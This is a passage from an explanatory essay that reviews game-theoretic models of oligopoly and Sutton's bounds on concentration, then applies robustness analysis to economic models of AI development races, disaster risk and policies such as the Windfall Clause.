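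Critics concluded that the theory said very little. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Many different games fit the known facts about a given market.
2. These games predict different outcomes, and sometimes opposite ones.
3. The available data rarely show which game the firms are playing.
4. An economist can therefore find a plausible game to match almost any outcome, so the theory excludes little.

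Peltzman (1991), in *The handbook of industrial organization*, reviewed a large survey of the field and complained of "an almost interminable series of special cases". According to Schmalensee, Fisher (1989) made the point more gently in *Games Economists Play*, saying that the new models mostly described what could happen, not what must happen. Sutton (1990) raised the worry in the title of an article, *Explaining everything, explaining nothing?*. Camerer (1991), in *Does Strategy Research Need Game Theory?*, included the charge that game theory "threatens to explain anything" in a list of forceful criticisms.

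### Price or quantity

*Oligopoly made simple* (2007) contrasts the two basic models of competition between a few sellers. Firms set prices in Bertrand's model, while in Cournot's they set quantities and the market determines the price.

Suppose two firms sell an identical product that costs 10 a unit to make, and customers buy 100 − p units at price p. If the firms set prices, each gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price reaches 10 and neither makes a profit. If they set quantities, each sells 30 units at a price of 40. Customers therefore seem better off when firms compete on price.

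The ranking reverses once the number of firms can change. Suppose entry costs 100 and firms enter as long as they can recover that cost. Under price competition, a second entrant would earn nothing, so only one firm enters and it charges the monopoly price of 55. Eight firms enter under quantity competition, and the price falls to 20. The last row of the table adds a cartel that any entrant can join.

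| How firms compete | Price with two firms | Firms that enter | Price after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| They set prices | 10 | 1 | 55 |
| They set quantities | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| They agree on a joint price | 55 | 20 | 55 |

### The folk theorem

Even if economists know which game the firms play, many outcomes may be possible when the game is repeated. According to the folk theorem, patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain almost any feasible average payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the least the others could force on it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who discount the future and make only threats they would be willing to carry out.

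For example, the two price-setting firms meet every month and agree on some price between 10 and 55, which earns them a joint profit of π a month.

1. A firm that keeps the agreement earns π/2 every month. If profit a month later is worth δ times as much as profit now, this is worth (π/2)/(1 − δ) in total.
2. A firm that slightly undercuts the agreed price takes almost the whole π once. Its rival then charges 10 for ever, so neither earns anything more.
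3. Keeping the agreement is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/2.

The profit π cancels in the last step, so the same condition applies to every price in the range. Real firms value next month's profit at far more than half of this month's, so the theory allows a price of 11, 30 or 55 for the same two firms with the same costs and customers.

A long record of prices would not help much either. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that almost anything an observer might see over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with equilibrium.

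The theorem leaves some predictions intact. For example, firms must be more patient to sustain a cartel of twenty than a cartel of two. With n firms, a firm that cheats takes the whole profit instead of 1/n of it, so the condition for collusion becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which rises with n.

### Whether data can identify the game

Economists had tried to settle such questions with statistics before they took up game theory. In 1951, Joe Bain found distinctly higher profits in American industries where the four largest firms made more than 70 per cent of sales. This fitted the view that a few large firms can collude easily. In 1973, Harold Demsetz offered another explanation, which was that firms much more efficient than their rivals will both grow large and earn high profits without colluding.

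In the 1980s, researchers tested the games directly on single industries. Timothy Bresnahan estimated a model of the American car market under different assumptions about how the manufacturers behaved. Collusion fitted the prices of 1954 and 1956 better, while competition fitted those of 1955, when prices fell sharply. This is good evidence that researchers can sometimes use data to tell games apart, but Bresnahan could do so only after fixing other parts of the model by assumption. He had to assume that cars differ only in quality, so that all buyers would rank them in the same order. Schmalensee counts this among the implausibly strong restrictions that such studies imposed on demand.

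### A bag of tools

Carl Shapiro gave the main defence of the models. His article *The Theory of Business Strategy* (1989) followed Fisher's in the same issue of the *RAND Journal of Economics*. In a survey published that year, which Schmalensee quotes, Shapiro called the variety of models "a virtue, not a defect". He compared the models to a bag of tools that an analyst uses, after learning the basic facts about an industry, to work out which strategic considerations matter in it.

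Schmalensee agrees, and adds that the models help the analyst decide which facts are basic. He doubts that the general laws Peltzman wanted exist, because real markets differ in too many ways that matter. Rasmusen (1992) also defends game theory as a method for building specialised models, in answer to similar complaints from sociologists and others in the journal *Rationality and Society*.

Researchers can use a disagreement between models to decide what to study, as the conflict between price and quantity competition shows. In 1983, David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that firms that first build capacity and then set prices can reach the same outcome as firms that set quantities. A firm that cannot quickly produce more has little reason to undercut its rivals, because it could not serve the extra customers. An analyst who is unsure which model applies should therefore find out how long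 it takes to expand production, which a factory manager would know.

This defence is more useful to someone who studies one industry closely than to a legislator who needs a rule for many industries, or to anyone concerned with a market that doesn't exist yet. Schmalensee acknowledges that the tools have not let economists use observable facts about a few sellers to predict how intensely those sellers will compete. Shapiro himself concluded that the field most needed further empirical tests. An article published by the Cato Institute quotes this conclusion and argues that neither theory nor empirical research gives much guidance for policy on markets with two sellers. If so, theory and research don't support leaving such markets alone any more than they support intervening.

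### Sutton's two conditions

John Sutton took a different approach in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). He accepted that many results are sensitive to a model's assumptions and looked for predictions that hold in every reasonable version of the model. These predictions relate concentration, the largest firms' share of sales, to sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover by leaving the market.

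In the models Sutton considered, firms first decide whether to enter and then compete for customers. In a review of *Sunk Cost and Market Structure*, Stewart explains that Sutton left the form of this competition open and summarised it as the "toughness of price competition". The argument requires only two conditions.

- Every active firm covers its costs, including the cost of entry.
- No profitable opening is left for a newcomer.

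When the cost of entry is fixed, the first condition is enough to produce a lower bound on concentration.

1. Let F be the cost of entry and M the profit that a monopolist would make before paying it. Firms that sell an identical product cannot together earn more than M, however they compete.
2. If N firms each cover F, then NF is at most M, so N is at most M/F.
3. The largest firm's share is at least the average share, 1/N. It is therefore at least F/M.

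In the earlier example, M is 2,025 and F is 100, so the market has room for at most 20 firms and the largest must have at least 5 per cent of sales. If the number of customers grows tenfold, M does too, and this lower bound on the largest firm's share falls to a tenth of its old value.

| Number of customers | Lower bound on largest share | Share if firms set quantities | Share if firms set prices |
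|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 10 times as many | 0.5% | 3.7% | 100% |
| 100 times as many | 0.05% | 1.1% | 100% |

The lower bound on market concentration falls towards zero as the market grows, and it holds in every game. Tougher competition leaves concentration further above the bound, because firms that expect low prices are less willing to enter.

Sutton's argument for the bound doesn't require firms to be equal in size, because the largest firm in any group is at least as large as the average. Many models of entry assume identical firms, and *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2019) defends this assumption for the long run by arguing that barriers to copying the best technology tend to disappear.

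### When firms can outspend each other

In some industries firms can attract customers by spending more on advertising or research, so the sunk cost is a choice and the second condition becomes important. Suppose a newcomer can spend K times as much as any existing firm, and that its profit before deducting this spending would be at least a fraction a of the industry's current sales, however many small rivals it faced.

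1. Let S be the industry's sales and C the largest firm's share. No firm sells more than CS, so none can afford to spend more than that.
2. A newcomer can therefore outspend everyone K times over for at most KCS, and it would earn at least aS.
3. If this is not a profitable opening, aS is at most KCS. The largest share C is therefore at least a/K.

The size of the market, S, cancels out. If K is 3 and a is 15 per cent, for example, the largest firm must have at least 5 per cent of sales in a market of any size. A hundred equal firms could not share a market worth $1 billion. Each would have sales of $10 million, so a newcomer could spend three times as much as any of them, up to $30 million, and earn $150 million. In a market worth $10 billion, it would have to spend up to $300 million but would earn $1.5 billion, because the cost of outspending rivals and the reward both grow in proportion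 to the market.

In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton extended the argument to research. High research spending does not always lead to high concentration, because a market may consist of several parts that need separate technologies. Makers of flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases, do a lot of research, but a design that suits one industrial use may be useless for another. If the market in the example had five such parts of equal size, a newcomer that outspent everyone in one of them would earn only 3 per cent of industry sales, and the bound would fall from 5 to 1 per cent.

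### Tests of the bounds

Sutton (1991) tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some products, such as salt and sugar, were advertised little, while others, such as breakfast cereals and soft drinks, were advertised heavily. For each group, he compared concentration with the size of the market relative to the cost of an efficient plant. He fitted a curve along the lower edge of the data rather than through the middle, because the theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration. Large markets could be fragmented where firms advertised little, but the minimum stayed well above zero where they advertised heavily.

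A few large markets, each with heavy advertising and hundreds of small firms, would have counted against this prediction, whatever game those firms were playing.

A change in British policy provided a different kind of test. *Price Competition and Market Structure* (1999) follows manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1977, after the abolition of cartels made price competition tougher. The tougher competition raised concentration, both in industries where sunk costs were fixed and in those where firms advertised or did research heavily. In the first table, moving from the cartel to quantity competition likewise raises concentration, cutting the number of firms from twenty to eight. The study also finds that larger markets are less concentrated where sunk costs are fixed, but not where advertising or research is intensive.

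Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel compared restaurants with daily newspapers in American cities. A better restaurant meal mostly requires more ingredients and labour for each customer, but a newspaper pays for better reporting once, however many copies it sells. Larger cities had many more restaurants, each with a small share of the market. They also had better newspapers, but the newspaper market did not fragment.

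*Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews fifteen years of research on the approach. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* (Lieberman, 2022) complicates the condition that every firm covers its costs. Lieberman examined 31 chemical products and, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry, found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to running costs. Firms that cannot recover their investment have little to gain by leaving, so a market may temporarily hold more firms than would choose to enter it if they were starting over.

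### What the bounds leave open

A lower bound on concentration is a weak prediction. In the example, it rules out a market with 21 firms but not a monopoly. The bound can also be too low to matter. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Lieberman concludes that sunk costs are seldom high enough to make manufacturing industries highly concentrated, though they are in some services, such as railways and electricity distribution.

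The approach does not completely avoid the problem of hidden details either. Researchers cannot observe a and K directly, so they usually sort industries by how much they spend on advertising or research. They can then predict that one group will have a higher bound than the other, but they cannot calculate the bound for a given industry.

A more serious limitation is that concentration does not measure welfare. The twenty-firm cartel is the least concentrated outcome in the first table, yet it charges the monopoly price and pays for entry twenty times. Customers and firms together gain about 1,040 from it, compared with 2,940 under the single firm and 3,200 under the eight firms that compete on quantity. A regulator who knew only that concentration was at its lower bound might be looking at the worst of the three markets.

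### A bound on disaster risk

A useful bound for an AI race would have to limit the disaster risk itself, because races with the same number of developers can carry very different risks. It would also have to hold in different games, whether developers move once or repeatedly and whatever they know about each other. Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound covers every equilibrium of their own game, but it applies only to that game.

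An argument like Sutton's first condition can produce a more general upper bound. Suppose n developers could gain at most V in total if there is no disaster, and each loses D if there is one. If one developer stays out, it gets 0 unless there is a disaster, which the others cause with probability at most q.

1. By staying out, a developer loses at most qD on average. In any equilibrium, it must do at least this well.
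2. If the disaster risk is p, the developers together get at most (1 − p)V − pnD.
3. This total must be at least −nqD, so p is at most (V + nqD)/(V + nD).

With two developers and V = 100, the ceiling on the disaster risk is as follows.

| Risk that a rival can create alone, q | Each developer loses 100 | Each developer loses 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 5% |
| 30% | 53% | 34% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

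If staying out of the race kept a developer safe, fear of disaster would limit the risk in any of these games. But if a single rival can cause a disaster on its own, this ceiling on risk rules nothing out. It never falls below q, however much developers have to lose. To make the bound informative, researchers would need to estimate how much danger the remaining developers could create after one withdrew. The true risk can also exceed the ceiling if developers underestimate the danger.

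Sutton's second condition would put a lower bound on the risk. If everyone were fully cautious, a developer might gain by cutting corners, and complete safety would then be unstable. In Sutton's argument, the newcomer's profit is what it earns after existing firms respond in the market. A lower bound for an AI race would likewise have to count only the part of a lead that remains after rivals respond. If rivals can see a developer cutting corners and speed up at once, that part may be zero, and so may the bound.

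## Which findings survive when the assumptions are varied?

Researchers have several ways to test how much a conclusion depends on its model's assumptions. These tests are easier than establishing a bound that covers every plausible AI race.

### Changing the numbers

The simplest test is to keep the same game and change its parameters, which can show exactly where one model's conclusion reverses. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers do this with sliders for their own probability of doom and other estimates.

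Changing one parameter at a time can mislead. In the first AI race model, with two teams, enmity e = 1 and a capability range μ = 4, letting each team see the other's capability raises the disaster risk from 8 to 23 per cent. If an analyst starts there and changes only μ, this openness never lowers the risk. If she changes only e, openness raises the risk at every value above about 0.1. She might conclude that secrecy is almost always safer, because only changing both parameters together would show her that openness lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent at e = 0.5 and μ = 1.

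### Changing the structure

Varying the parameters of one game can't show what would happen in a different kind of game. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins advised studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives an example from ecology. In a simple model, a pesticide that kills both predators and prey raises the number of prey relative to predators. The result survives several changes to the equations, so it seems to come from the models' shared assumption that predators live on the prey.

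Some work on AI races varies the assumptions of an existing model. Han and colleagues extend their two-team race to larger groups, to disasters that harm everyone, and to longer-lasting penalties for developers caught cutting corners. Cimpeanu and colleagues study the same race on networks.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models may agree only because they share an assumption. If one of the models were known to be true, a result that held in all of them would also be true. But if all the models are false, a result they agree on can be false too.

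One reply is that robustness tests have a more modest purpose. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, separate a model's main causal claims from the assumptions that economists add to make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives changes to those assumptions, economists can be more confident that it follows from the causal claims, but they still need evidence that the causal claims are true.

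This matters for AI races because the models are closely related. Bova and colleagues add a donation pledge to the 2013 model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues include that model as a special case. Agreement among the three papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models would be.

### Reporting the extremes

Edward Leamer complained in *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983) that economists tried many statistical models and published the ones they liked. He suggested reporting the highest and lowest estimates from a range of reasonable models. In his example, an analyst could conclude from the same United States data that executions prevented murders or caused them, depending on which other influences the analyst took seriously.

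*Sensitivity Analyses Would Help* (1985) counts a conclusion as sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful.

For the earlier comparison of five teams with two, his method would give a range of −1.7 to +27 percentage points for the change in risk, so the sign is fragile. The method is strict, since a single implausible model can make a good finding look fragile.

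### Proving a result for every game in a class

A researcher can sometimes prove a result without choosing a specific game. Banks (1990), in *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games*, considered disputes in which one country privately knows how well it would do in a war. He showed that a stronger country is at least as likely to end up fighting as a weaker one, whatever the order of offers and replies. Otherwise, either the strong or the weak country would do better by behaving like the other.

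Fey and Ramsay (2011) extended this approach in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Fey and Ramsay found that an equilibrium can rule out war completely only if the joint cost of war is large enough. Results like this, which hold in every game of a broad class, are rare, but they apply even when we don't know which game the countries are playing.

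### How far Gan's results hold

No published study appears to vary assumptions systematically across several AI race models. The closest is an appendix in which Gan tests a single calibrated race, mostly by changing one input at a time.

According to the appendix, removing competition for the commercial prize in the baseline lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent. This eliminates 91 per cent of the extra danger from racing compared with a common rule.

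| Change from the baseline | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Computing power doubles every 20 months instead of 6 | 89% |
| Prize cut to a third of its size | 86% |
| Five laboratories instead of three | 83% |
| Catastrophe probability at full speed 50% | 86% |
| Catastrophe probability at full speed 25% | 69% |
| Catastrophe probability at full speed 15% | 35% |

Laboratories race faster than a common rule would allow in all of these cases, but the explanation for their speed is less stable. They race partly because of the contest and partly because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. In Gan's model, if each laboratory is first made to count all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent of the baseline gap. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, removing the contest closes 65 per cent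 of the gap, and this average drops to 44 per cent when the full-speed catastrophe probability is 25 per cent.

The calibration itself fails in some cases. No value of the contest's decisiveness makes laboratories choose the 50 per cent research share that Gan assumes if any of these conditions holds:

- The takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.
- The full-speed catastrophe probability is below about 11.8 per cent.
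- A 12-month pause at the start would still leave a catastrophe probability above about 49 per cent.
- State risk makes up more than about 79 per cent of the hazard.

The laboratories keep racing in these cases. They race even harder in a short takeoff, as in the earlier examples. When the probability of catastrophe is very low, they would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize.

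The second condition is a serious limitation, because the median AI researcher in surveys Gan cites puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, below the limit. But Gan argues that the probability for a takeoff at full speed should be higher than these general estimates.

Some of the stability also arises because Gan usually readjusts other parameters after each change so that the model still matches its targets. With this readjustment, changing the assumed safety share leaves every number the same. If the other parameters stay fixed, as in the earlier table on safety research, a higher safety share lowers the risk. None of these tests lets laboratories change speed in response to each other during the race, which Gan acknowledges could alter the results.

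### Does enmity always raise the risk?

The finding most likely to be robust is that enmity makes a race more dangerous. Higher enmity never lowers the disaster risk in the equilibria that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' contest, or in Stafford and colleagues' race. In Stafford and colleagues' model, most other parameters can either raise or lower the risk. Their enmity result covers only the safest equilibria, however, so enmity might have a different effect in others.

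These models differ in timing and in the rule for picking a winner, but they all assume the same ranking of outcomes. Orzack and Sober's objection therefore applies, since the models may agree because they share this assumption and not because the finding is true. An argument like Banks's shows how much follows from the payoffs alone.

Suppose a developer's payoff is 1 if it wins the race safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the developer's enmity towards its rivals. Only the developer knows e, so rivals cannot react to it, and the developer cannot infer anything about them from it. If S is the probability of no disaster and L is the probability that a rival wins safely, the developer's expected payoff is S − eL.

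1. Compare a mild developer with enmity e and a hostile one with enmity e′. In equilibrium, neither gains by copying the other. The mild one gets S and L, and the hostile one gets S′ and L′.
2. The mild developer's choice implies S − eL ≥ S′ − eL′. The hostile developer's choice implies S′ − e′L′ ≥ S − e′L.
3. Adding these gives (e′ − e)(L − L′) ≥ 0, so the hostile developer allows its rivals no more safe wins than the mild one does.
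4. By the first inequality in step 2, S − S′ is at least e(L − L′), which cannot be negative. The disaster risk is therefore at least as high with the hostile developer.

For example, a cautious plan might give a developer a 50 per cent chance of winning, its rivals a 40 per cent chance, and a 10 per cent risk of disaster. A reckless plan might raise the developer's chance to 65 per cent, cut its rivals' chance to 10 per cent, and raise the risk of disaster to 25 per cent. The developer prefers the reckless plan if its enmity is above 0.5.

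The result holds for any number of rivals and any rule for choosing the winner, whether or not losers can also cause disasters. But it doesn't account for how rivals respond to hostility they can see. In the two-state contest with public information, their response makes matters worse, because each state becomes less careful when the other does.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is a partial counterexample. Its nearest equivalent to enmity is β, the rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit. A higher β makes a safe pace easier to sustain when the hazard above the safety threshold is constant.

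A higher β can also help sustain racing if the hazard grows as capability moves further above the threshold. In the earlier example, racing is an equilibrium if its effective hazard is at most 10 per cent a year. Suppose instead that the hazard of racing starts at zero and rises by 4 percentage points each year.

| Profit growth lost to a rival's progress, per year | Effective hazard of racing, per year | Equilibria |
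|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10.5% | Pacing only |
| 15 points | 9.6% | Pacing and racing |

With a higher β, the firms' profits grow more slowly, so later years, when racing is most dangerous, matter less to them. More harmful rivalry can therefore make either pacing or racing easier to sustain in this model. The general argument doesn't apply to this model because both firms know β and care about when a disaster happens as well as whether it does.

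Enmity can also have no effect, as in the least cautious equilibrium of the 2013 model under public information.

### Sharing the prize

The Windfall Clause that Bova and colleagues analyse works like a reduction in enmity. If the winner donates a share τ of its profits, and every firm regards the donation as a fraction d as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

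This is lower than e whenever d is below 1, even if firms would rather let a rival keep the money than see it donated. The donation is worth the same to the winner and the losers, so it gives nobody a reason to race. If d is 1, the clause has no effect on safety.

Firms must also be willing to sign the clause. With two firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5 and public capabilities during the race, each expects a payoff of 0.58 without the clause. A pledge to donate everything would make the race completely safe and give each firm 1 − d, so both gain if d is below 0.42. With five firms, the expected payoff without the clause is only 0.33, so all five gain if d is below 0.67. Bova and colleagues find more generally that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous.

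A leader may still want to sign once it knows its position. If its safety level would otherwise be 0.4 and d is also 0.4, a pledge of 71 per cent leads it to take full precautions and raises its payoff from 0.40 to 0.71. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway would only lose money by signing. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its pledge.

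Gan's model has no enmity parameter, but a smaller prize reduces the danger there too. Cutting the prize from three times the size of a laboratory's ordinary business to the same size lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. It would also make unilateral pledges less effective, because rivals tend to respond to a pledge by speeding up when the prize is small.

### What would need to be measured

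The table lists the main policy conclusions, the models on each side, and the assumption that reverses each conclusion. Some of these assumptions are about things companies already record, such as how they use their computing power, while others are about dangers that nobody has yet observed.

| Policy conclusion | Models for | Models against | Assumption that reverses it | Could anyone measure it? |
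|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer competitors make a race safer | Armstrong and colleagues in most cases; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan | Armstrong and colleagues, with private information and high μ | How much cutting corners helps a team win | Partly, from the time that safety work adds to a project |
| Developers should hide their capabilities | Armstrong and colleagues at high μ or enmity | Emery-Xu and colleagues at low decisiveness; Fudenberg and Koh | Decisiveness; whether rivals can respond during the race | Partly, from how often small leads have lasted |
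| Keeping a laggard behind is safer | Armstrong and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues at moderate enmity | Stafford and colleagues, with a hostile and capable laggard | Enmity and the laggard's capability | In experiments, though Fernández Domingos and Han varied neither |
| Safety research lowers risk | Gan; Fudenberg and Koh | Stafford and colleagues at moderate enmity | Whether developers are holding back only because deployment is dangerous | Partly, from finished systems that developers have not released |
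| Limits on computing power make AI safer | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, with many firms; Jensen and colleagues if θ is above α/β | The same two models, with few firms or a lower θ | Market size; how quickly safety improves with computing power | Partly, with experiments on safety methods |
| Slower development lowers risk | Gan | Trammell and Aschenbrenner, when state risk dominates | Whether safety research continues at full speed | Yes, from laboratories' computing budgets |
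| One developer's restraint slows its rivals | Emery-Xu and colleagues' contest; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Gan, with many laboratories or a small prize | The size of the prize relative to ordinary business | Roughly, from revenues and market values |
| Rivals can be cautious without an enforcer | Fudenberg and Koh, unless the hazard is low; Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Tan | Whether a developer avoids danger by holding back | Poorly, because it requires an estimate of the danger |
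| Lower enmity or a shared prize reduces risk | Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues; Bova and colleagues; Gan on the prize | Fudenberg and Koh in some cases | Whether mutual harm also reduces what rivals gain by racing together | Partly, from how one company's releases affect another's revenue |
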